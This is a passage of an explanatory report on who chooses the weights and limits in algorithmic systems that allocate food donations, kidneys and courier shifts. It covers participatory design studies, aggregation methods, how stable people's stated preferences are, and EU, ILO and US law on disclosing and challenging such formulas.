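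The case is weaker when the harm falls on other people. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) applies the economic idea of externalities, meaning harms or benefits to third parties. In its example, a company assigns time slots at the water cooler to shorten the queue, and employees lose the conversations they used to have there. The paper suggests adding such effects to the objective, with a weight on each, but somebody must choose those weights too. Liability helps only with harms that the operator has to pay for. The delivery firm refunds late customers, so it has a reason to give lateness a weight, but it pays nothing when a driver gets home exhausted.

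Experts or an internal review board can foresee consequences that a busy manager would miss, and can treat similar cases alike. Experts are well placed to say, for example, how many hours someone can drive before their reactions slow. Kidney exchanges, which swap donors between patients whose own willing donors are incompatible, already rely on committees to set priorities. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, say the resulting weights are often opaque and ad hoc. They also doubt that medical training helps much in judging how important it is that a patient has small children. A surgeon can estimate how long a transplant will last, but has no special authority on whether parents should come first. Another weakness of an internal board is that its members usually work for the operator.

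### The people affected, together or one by one

Affected people know about burdens that no manager records, and they have to live with the result. A vote suits a choice between a few plans that everyone can understand. A panel suits a trade-off that takes hours to explain, and bargaining suits organised groups that can offer each other something. People can also help to write the rule itself. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for sharing out a community budget, participants decide how much weight to give individual votes relative to the values they have agreed on together, before the algorithm funds any projects.

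Asking people for their preferences can still leave out what they want most. A parent asked to rank five poor schools, for example, has no way to ask for a better one. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the case of software that assigns students to schools to argue that participation based on individual preferences may hinder social justice.

Letting each user choose the weights is attractive because nobody has to accept a stranger's priorities. It suits settings that mainly affect the person who chooses them, such as whether a courier should ring the bell or how a feed ranks posts by the user's own values. It can't settle a trade-off between people. Suppose a driver can reach Ana at noon and Ben at half past, or the other way round, and the app lets customers say how much punctuality matters to them. If Ana chooses 5 out of 10, Ben can choose 10 to get priority, and Ana can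 then do the same. The firm must then use some other rule to decide between them. It could charge for high settings, which favours richer customers, or give everyone the same number of points to allocate over a month, which favours people who order rarely. If all the customers choose 10 and the firm tries to satisfy them all, the drivers, who never saw the setting, have to work longer.

### How a food charity shared the decision

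Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue for their paper *WeBuildAI*. The Pittsburgh charity's volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations on a busy day, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the food. The charity wanted software to recommend recipients, so it had to decide how far volunteers should drive to reach people in greater need.

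Three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six from donors and six volunteers took part (one "volunteer" was a couple). They built the system in four steps:

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and other factors. Software used the answers to estimate a weight for each factor.
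2. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the first model.
3. The fifteen looked at how both models handled new comparisons and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the available recipients. The Borda rule combines the rankings: with ten recipients, first place earns nine points, second place eight, and last place none. The dispatcher sees the twelve highest totals and makes the final choice.

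The third step let people reject a learned model that misrepresented them. Four of the five who kept their own rules felt those rules weighed what mattered to them better. The fifth, from a shelter, kept his own rules even though they matched only 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

Lee and colleagues then ran the combined system on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

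| Measure | Dispatchers | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in recipients' areas | $42,255 | $40,275 |

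In the simulation, the food reached more organisations, in somewhat poorer areas, over shorter distances. But the simulation didn't test whether volunteers would accept the trips or whether pantries would have room in their fridges. It also can't show how much of the gain came from participation. Lee and colleagues explain the dispatchers' uneven choices partly by memory, since dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had recently used. Software that checked the whole list might therefore have achieved much of the same gain even if one employee had written its formula, but the test didn't include that comparison.

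Participation did correct some assumptions. Staff had expected volunteers to care most about travel time, and one employee began to doubt this after seeing the volunteers' models. The employees also found they disagreed about how much weight to give poverty and an organisation's size. Most participants came to trust the charity more, but one volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to the factors she cared about.

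Lee and colleagues called a field deployment their next step. In the lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026), Procaccia, one of the system's designers, still presents only the results on historical donations, so it is unclear whether the charity ever used the system for live decisions. Researchers have continued to use the participants' answers as test data for other ways of combining people's views.

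### Vote shares, voting rules and missing voters

All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%, and the system used these shares. Each employee's model therefore had about 15 votes in every 100, and each donor's had fewer than two.

Suppose that a donation could go to a nearby pantry, a farther pantry in a poorer area, or a shelter, and that the members of each group agree among themselves.

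| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Nearby pantry | Shelter | Farther pantry |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Farther pantry | Shelter | Nearby pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Farther pantry | Nearby pantry | Shelter |
| Donors | 11 | Shelter | Farther pantry | Nearby pantry |

With two points for a first choice and one for a second, the nearby pantry wins with 111 points, against 97 for the farther pantry and 92 for the shelter. If each group had 25 votes, the farther pantry would win easily. It would also win under the original shares if the shelter were closed that afternoon, because groups with 54 of the 100 votes prefer it to the nearby pantry. The Borda rule lets a third option affect the choice between the other two even when nobody changes their opinion of those two, so a filter on opening hours can redirect the food.

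The choice of voters matters at least as much. The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew little about how the food reached them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them. Those organisations included an animal shelter, whose employee had as many votes as the director of a pantry serving 200 people a month. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers planned to recruit more widely for the next version, including among clients.

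An operator could average everyone's weights instead of holding a vote. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can leave a minority with no influence on the outcome. The food charity's participants, for example, disagreed about whether to favour large or small organisations. If 70% of them gave size a weight of +1, 30% gave it −1 and nobody cared about anything else, the average would be +0.4 and the software would always favour the larger organisation.

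Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which treats each person's set of weights as a direction and picks the direction with the smallest average squared angle to all of them. They prove that if the options are spread evenly in every direction, a group that makes up 30% of the population will agree with at least 30% of the pairwise rankings in the long run.

In the example, the majority and minority are 180 degrees apart. With one other factor, say time since the last donation, the angular mean lies 54 degrees from the majority. The result then agrees with the majority in 70% of comparisons and with the minority in 30%. But the weights are about 0.59 on size and 0.81 on the other factor, which neither group asked for. The method also doesn't determine whether a long wait should count for or against an organisation, because both versions are equally close to the voters. The minority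 gets the right share of agreements, but it might not recognise the result as a compromise.

People rarely have exactly opposite preferences. Baharav and colleagues compared five methods on three sets of real preferences, including those from the food charity, and found that people agreed enough for every method to give each person a proportional share. The methods' results differed only when the researchers selected people who disagreed more. It is therefore worth measuring how much people disagree before arguing about how to combine their answers.

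### Answers that don't hold still

All these methods assume that a person's answers reveal their weights. The best-studied test of this assumption is the kidney exchange. Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people which attributes should affect a patient's priority, and used the three most popular to describe eight imaginary patients. Another 289 people chose between the patients in every pair. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness was chosen in 94% of comparisons, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission was chosen in 6.4%.

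The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

chance of choosing patient i over patient j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The most preferred patient scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. By the formula, about 81% of people would choose the first over the second. That percentage measures how reliably people choose, not how much more they value one life than another. Nobody had answered a question about one patient against four, but software that maximised the total score would save one patient of the first kind over four of the second, because 4 × 0.236 is only 0.94.

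Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties between solutions that gave the most transplants. In simulations covering five years, the software matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores. With them, it matched the most favoured kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured. The scores helped or harmed patients most when their blood type made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order made very little difference, so only the order had to be right for breaking ties. Even so, the researchers advised against using the scores in a real exchange without involving patients, donors and medical staff.

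How a survey asks its questions can influence the answers. Freedman and colleagues gave age as an example of an attribute, and 80 of the 100 people listed it. The researchers accept that their example was probably part of the reason. At the food charity, one employee prioritised travel time when she made comparisons but favoured poorer areas when she wrote scoring rules. She said the comparisons made her think of daily operations and the rules made her think of ideals.

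People also answer the same question differently on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave people kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, 52 people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on controversial cases, but less than 1% of the time on easy ones. People took longer when they departed from their usual answer, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason.

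Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible cases, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Models of a simulated respondent who followed one fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time, so perhaps half of the apparent inconsistency came from fitting models to 60 answers.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found much the same in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*. They followed 404 people over three to five sessions, and participants' answers to repeated cases varied 6% to 20% of the time. Some participants came to rely on fewer factors, while others seemed to answer more randomly. An operator should probably respect a change that came from reconsidering and ignore one that came from boredom, but it can't reliably tell them apart from the choices alone.

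A person's view may also be impossible to express as a weight. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight per unit can't express. For example, somebody might care whether a patient has children, but not how many. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview.

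Asking people is still useful. Their answers to easy cases were very stable, and most of the unstable answers were on close calls. An operator can repeat its questions on different days and in different forms, then check whether the spread of answers affects the decision. If a panel's answers imply anything from 0.80 to 2 euros per late minute, the delivery firm should run Plan B, because every value in that range favours it. If they imply 0.40 to 0.70 euros, they don't settle the choice between Plans A and B, and the firm should show the panel the two finished plans.

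### Bargaining over an algorithm

In a survey, each weight is a separate question, but a union can accept one change in return for another. Suppose the drivers' union asks for a ten-hour limit on shifts. The firm would have to replace Plan A with Plan B, which costs 100 euros a day more in wages and saves 90 euros in refunds. If the firm accepts the net cost of 10 euros a day, the union might agree to an earlier start on Saturdays. But customers have no part in the negotiation, and the two sides could just as easily agree on something that makes deliveries later.

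In December 2021, Just Eat's delivery company in Spain signed an agreement with the unions CCOO and UGT that covers algorithms as well as pay and hours. The company must inform workers' representatives about the algorithms it uses to manage staff, including the relevant data they use to organise work. A joint committee of company and union members handles this information. The agreement also prohibits using data, such as a rider's sex or nationality, where this could violate fundamental rights.

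This lets representatives ask about a scoring rule before anyone loses a shift because of it, whereas the Italian unions had to take Deliveroo to court and never saw its formula. But it gives them much less power to change the rule. The committee can question how the software treats a rider's availability, but the company still sets the weight unless the unions negotiate a limit on it. Representatives also need enough technical help to know what to ask for.

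### A minimum procedure

Whoever chooses, and whether or not the law requires consultation, an operator can do four things for every weight or limit that shifts a cost from one group to another:

- **Name the decision-maker.** If a panel votes, one person should still be responsible for putting its decision into the software correctly.
- **Write down the reasons before the change goes live.** They belong in the inventory entry, alongside the rejected alternatives.
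- **Reply to objections.** The reply should say whether the objection changed the decision and, if not, why not.
- **Set a date for reconsideration.** As Champion notes, the available trade-offs shift over time as new data arrive, so a sensible choice in January may be a poor one by June.

Suppose a driver objects that the lateness weight of 0.5 leads to eleven-hour shifts. The manager's reply should do more than acknowledge the concern. She could answer that Plan B would shorten the longest shift by an hour at a net cost of 10 euros a day, that the firm will try it for three months, and that she will decide by 1 June whether to keep it. Or she could refuse and explain what the firm uses the 10 euros for. People who lose a majority vote should get a reply too. *The Axiom of Consent* accepts that requiring unanimity may make some decisions impossible, but denies that this justifies presenting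 a lower threshold as the same standard.

The firm should also say what happens if the date passes without a decision. If the old weight stays in force, a manager who likes it has a reason to postpone the meeting. The meeting will probably happen if the ten-hour limit takes effect automatically on 2 June.

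## Legal rights to see and challenge an objective

The delivery firm's manager can promise to reconsider a weight by 1 June, then refuse to show anyone how she reached her decision. Without a legal right to see and challenge the objective, drivers depend on her goodwill. A reviewer can compare laws that might provide this right by asking who may see the specification and in how much detail, who may challenge it, and whether a successful challenge changes the formula or only one person's result.

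| Law | Who may see | What they see | Who may challenge | What a remedy can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Platform workers, their representatives, regulators | Main parameters and their relative importance | Workers, representatives, regulators | One decision, and sometimes the system |
| ILO Convention No. 193 | Platform workers and their organisations | That a system is in use, and how far it affects their work | Workers who lose pay or their account | One decision |
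| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The person whom a decision concerns | How their data led to the decision | That person, regulators | Usually one decision |
| Digital Services Act | Users; regulators and approved researchers see more | Main ranking criteria, with reasons for their importance | Users, regulators | The ranking system, if a regulator acts |
| AI Act | Regulators | What the system is designed to optimise for | Regulators, including after a complaint | The system, if it breaks the Act |
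| California and New York quota laws | Warehouse workers, state officials | The quota and the worker's own speed data | Workers, state officials | The quota, if it prevents breaks or safe work |

### What couriers can learn under the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, gives workers more detail than most of these laws. A platform that uses software to make or support decisions about its workers must tell them the main parameters, the relative importance of each and how their behaviour affects the result. Workers get a short version by their first working day and before any change that affects their working conditions, and they can ask for the full version. Their representatives get the full version before the platform starts using the system.

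The directive doesn't say whether "relative importance" means numbers. Glovo could list the four components of its Florence score in order of weight, but that list could describe a split of 90, 5, 3 and 2 as well as the real one, in which the largest component had 45%. A courier deciding whether to give up her Saturday evenings would want to know the actual weights. She would also want to know that Glovo rescaled each component against other riders in the city, but a platform might argue that this isn't a main parameter. National courts will probably have to settle both points.

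Some of the directive's rules restrict the specification itself and can exclude an input or a time limit, whatever weight the platform gives it. A platform may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or use personal data to predict whether somebody will join a union or take collective action. It also may not run its software in a way that puts undue pressure on workers or endangers their health, although this rule protects only those with an employment relationship.

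At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how individual decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, with workers' representatives involved. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed somebody's rights, it must take the steps needed to prevent a repeat, which can include changing the system or switching it off. Individual complaints can therefore lead to a change in the formula, but only on narrow grounds. A courier who thinks that busy hours count for too much has not shown discrimination or an infringed right.

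Employees' representatives have more opportunity to challenge an objective, because the platform must consult them on decisions likely to introduce a system or substantially change one. They can bring in an expert of their choice if they need one. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it pays the expert's costs, provided they are proportionate. A union could therefore have an expert test a proposed weight before it takes effect.

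Representatives of self-employed couriers don't get these consultation rights, and they can see the information about the system only to protect the couriers' personal data. Whether couriers count as employees therefore also determines whether their representatives have a right to discuss the formula. The directive helps couriers by presuming an employment relationship where the facts show that the platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise.

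### After the December deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, and that about ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions warned that other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. The directive forbids governments from using it as grounds for reducing protection.

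The delay matters to a courier in Berlin because a directive is addressed to governments, so she generally can't enforce it against a private company until Germany passes a law. A German court should still interpret existing law in line with the directive where possible. Governments that are late can face fines. Simet and Bacciarelli point out that the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany 34 million euros in 2025 for its delay with a directive on whistleblowers. The courier would receive none of that money. Until Germany passes the law, she can use the GDPR, which applies directly.

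### Weaker rights in the ILO convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted a treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. Bot Populi reports that the United States and New Zealand voted against it and that fourteen governments abstained, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (No. 193, 2026) covers self-employed workers as well as employees. Platforms would have to tell workers that they use automated systems and how far these affect working conditions or access to work. The text doesn't mention parameters or weights, so a platform might comply by telling workers only that a score helps determine who books first.

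The right to challenge a decision is also limited. A worker can ask for a written explanation of any significant decision that harms their working arrangements or access to work. But the convention provides for a review only when the platform withholds money, suspends or deactivates an account, or ends the working relationship. A courier who loses half her shifts after her score falls would get an explanation but no review.

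The convention binds only countries that ratify it. It comes into force twelve months after the second ratification, so it can't take effect before June 2027. No country appears to have ratified it yet. Unions in Mauritius were pressing their government to ratify in September 2026, according to *Mauritius*, a report by BWI, an international federation of construction unions.

Even after ratification, the convention wouldn't protect everyone managed by software. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* notes that people in conventional organisations may face similar automated control but have different safeguards. An Amazon warehouse worker with an idle scanner is one example.

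### The credit score behind a ten-euro phone contract

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Platform Work Directive also covers decisions that software merely supports.

A woman in Austria spent years trying to enforce that right. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes how a mobile operator refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this did not explain her score. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing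 more.

She went back to court, and the judge appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert said it should disclose at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. It should also give her a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation.

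An invented example shows why she would need all this. Suppose the agency averages a mark for age and a mark for address, each out of 100, and approves anyone who reaches 60. She gets 90 for age and 20 for address, so her score is 55. She could be told, truthfully, that the marks are weighted equally and still not know that her address is the problem. If the next group of postcodes gets 40, moving across the road would raise her score to 65 and get her the contract.

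The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court's decision, and summarised its ruling in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate for the company to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute, so the court in Vienna still had to determine what the agency must disclose.

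The suggested what-if explanation is good for finding mistakes. If the agency has an old postcode for the woman, she can ask it to correct the record and recalculate her score. The explanation is less useful for disputing a value judgement. She learns that another address would have got her the contract, but not why address should count as much as age. Correcting her record also does not help her neighbours.

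### Disclosures that were too vague to use

The Austrian case is typical of a wider problem, though the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. In December 2023 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 10 million euros for failing to inform drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Other examples are Uber's unlinked files for British drivers, the rider rating that Glovo's Italian company couldn't at first explain, and X's code releases without weights.

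A practical test of a disclosure is whether a reader can use it to calculate the effect of changing one thing. X's August release nearly passes because it included the weights. A reader who also has a post's predicted probabilities can compute its score and see how a different reply weight would change it. The credit agency's statement fails, as does a list of parameters in order of importance. Uber's files had the opposite fault, with plenty of numbers but no explanation of how Uber set the pay.

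Nobody can yet say whether disclosures under the Platform Work Directive will be better. A regulator could test this fairly cheaply by giving twenty couriers a platform's explanation, asking each to predict how a missed shift would affect their score, and comparing the predictions with the software's results.

### Trade secrets

Companies often object that the details are trade secrets. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the company has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The objection has some force, because a competitor could copy a demand forecast that took years to build, and people can game a published formula.

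The credit agency relied on this argument, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a business secret. The EU Court held that the GDPR doesn't permit such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR's preamble also says that protecting secrets should not lead a company to refuse all information.

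The Platform Work Directive takes a similar approach to litigation. National courts must be able to order a platform to disclose confidential evidence they consider relevant, and must have ways to protect it. EU law on the theft of trade secrets already offers a model, under which a judge can restrict documents to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers. Convention No. 193 is less balanced, since it directs governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information but doesn't set out how to weigh that protection against a worker's need to see the information.

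Under these procedures a company can't settle the dispute just by claiming a trade secret, but the people affected may still never see the formula. A judge can read the weights in private and check whether they break the law. The couriers know how losing a Saturday affects them, but they can't comment on weights they haven't seen.

Considering each part of the specification separately would help. Couriers have to follow the definition of a missed shift, and many could work it out from experience, so keeping it secret protects very little. The same is probably true of a cut-off for early booking. A learned model that forecasts demand street by street is more valuable to a competitor and less useful to a courier. A court could release the definition and the cut-off and keep the model confidential.

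### Objectives that regulators can inspect

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. X could comply by writing that replies count for more than likes because they show greater interest, without disclosing that a reply's weight in August 2026 was ten times that of a like.

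Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year how their services, including their recommender systems, contribute to systemic risks, such as threats to elections or children's wellbeing. They must reduce those risks, if necessary by adapting the ranking, and pay for an independent audit. They must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

Regulators can order these companies to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, though a platform may ask for a request to be changed if it would expose trade secrets or weaken security. A regulator can therefore challenge the objective itself, for example by finding that a ranking formula promotes self-harm videos to teenagers and that the company has done too little about it. A user can complain to the regulator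 or contest the demotion of their own post, but has no right to have the reply weight changed.

So far, enforcement has been more visible on access to data than on the weights used to rank posts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine didn't require X to change how it ranks posts.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an inventory of the specification. Under Annex IV, the developer of a high-risk system must document the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and the relevance of the different parameters. High-risk systems include those that allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, and those that monitor workers' performance. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed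 that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for these systems.

Regulators can demand the Annex IV file, but workers have no right to read it. An affected person can ask the operator to explain the system's role in a significant decision, but the explanation covers only that decision.

- The developer writes the file, while the operator often sets the weights. The documentation for the firm's software might describe a default weight of 1 and contain nothing about the manager's 0.5.
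- The Act covers only software that meets its definition of AI. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on that definition exclude some traditional mathematical optimisation, so a conventional routing solver may fall outside it. A simple score that follows rules written entirely by people may do so too.

A reviewer should therefore find out whether the Act applies before relying on the file, and then compare the file with the settings in use.

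### Quotas in American warehouses

California's warehouse-quota law took effect in January 2022, and New York's followed in June 2023. Both require large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of every quota, including the number of tasks in a given period and the possible consequences of missing it. Workers can ask for their own speed data. In New York they can also request combined data on colleagues who do similar work at the same site, to see whether a target is unusual.

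These laws regulate the number a worker has to meet. A quota may not prevent people from taking breaks, using the toilet or working safely. In California, a worker can ask a court to suspend a quota that breaks the rules on safety or on meal and rest breaks, which would help everyone subject to it. The laws would still allow an exhausting quota if it left room for breaks and met safety rules.

In the best-documented enforcement case, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 for failing to provide written quotas at two warehouses, counting 59,017 violations at $100 each. The case depended on what counted as a quota. Amazon argued that it had no fixed quotas because it assessed workers against their colleagues, and it appealed. The Commissioner regarded that peer comparison as the kind of system the law was meant to prevent.

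Suppose managers warn the slowest 5% of workers each week. The pace needed to avoid a warning might be 290 items an hour one week and 310 the next, and nobody would know it until the week ended. If the employer could avoid the law by calling this practice an assessment, it would have to disclose less than an employer with a fixed target of 300. New York has much less public record of enforcement.

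### A courier challenges her score

Suppose Elena delivers food in Milan, and Italy's new law follows the directive's wording. Her platform lets couriers book shifts early if they attended at least 90% of their last 20 booked shifts. She missed three shifts with a fever and a fourth because the app crashed. Her score falls to 80%, so she can't book early, and most of the evening shifts are gone by the time she can book.

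She begins by requesting her records, the main parameters and an explanation. Narrow questions will get her further than a demand for "the algorithm". She asks which shifts counted as missed, how late a worker has to be for a shift to count as missed, where the cut-off is, which absences the platform excuses, and what her score would have been without the fever.

The platform has to explain the decision in plain language without undue delay. It must also give her a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the reasons. If the decision affects an essential aspect of her contract, she should receive written reasons by the day it takes effect, although the platform may dispute that late booking affects an essential aspect. The platform replies that the cut-off is 90%, with no exception for illness.

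Elena asks for a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. The reviewer agrees that the crash wasn't her fault and removes that shift from the calculation.

| How the platform treats the absences | Shifts attended | Shifts counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all four | 16 | 20 | 80% |
| Excuses the crash | 16 | 19 | 84% |
| Excuses the crash and the fever | 16 | 16 | 100% |

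Her score is now correct under the platform's rule, but she still can't book early. If the reviewer considers the rule lawful, her individual case ends here. A sympathetic reviewer might excuse the fever and restore her score to 100%, but the formula would stay in place, and the next courier with a fever would have to ask for the same favour.

Individual review is still useful because platforms make many ordinary mistakes. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third had lost access to an account at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

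The directive's deadlines may cause confusion because they start on different dates. The platform has two weeks from Elena's request to reply, but if its decision infringed her rights, it must correct the decision within two weeks of making it. If she makes her request ten days after the decision, the reply is due by day 24 and the correction, on a literal reading, by day 14.

To challenge the rule, Elena needs evidence from other people. The directive requires platforms to give couriers a private way to contact each other and their representatives. Couriers can also have their data sent straight to a third party, such as a union. Suppose the union finds that 200 couriers fell below 90% last year, and that 60 of them would have stayed above it if the platform had excused certified illness. The union can take this to the platform and ask for the two-yearly evaluation to cover it. If the evaluation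 finds a high risk of discrimination against disabled couriers, the platform must take steps to prevent it. This is the first legal duty that might lead the platform to rewrite the formula, though it could instead keep the formula and have staff approve exceptions.

The union could also complain to Italy's data protection authority, which enforces the directive's rules on automated systems where data protection is concerned. The maximum fine, as for serious breaches of the GDPR, is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

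A recent case against Uber suggests how long a legal challenge might take and how much it might change. In 2020 a French human rights group complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch data protection authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam, and in August 2026 it fined Uber almost 825 million euros over practices between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber will appeal.

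According to CNIL, the finding concerned software that blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings without human involvement. Uber could remedy that by having someone check each case before blocking the driver, without changing the rating threshold. The check would help a driver with one malicious review, but it would do less for a driver whose passengers mark down anyone with her accent, because her rating really would be below the threshold. In Glovo's case, the Italian authority did order checks for discriminatory customer feedback, but it let the company set the weights.

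Finally, the union can go to court on Elena's behalf or in support of her, and ask the judge to order the platform to produce the formula. If the judge decides that counting illness as unreliability is discriminatory, as the Bologna court did with Deliveroo's score, the platform will have to stop. It can still choose what replaces the rule, and might excuse certified illness, allow everyone three absences, or drop attendance and rely more on customer ratings, which could leave Elena worse off.

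Suppose instead that Elena had never been ill and had missed the shifts to watch football. She thinks the 90% cut-off is too strict and 75% would be fair. She could still get an explanation and a review, but no regulator or court would lower the cut-off unless she could show that it broke a law. To get 75%, she would need a union that can bargain for it or a legislature willing to set the number.
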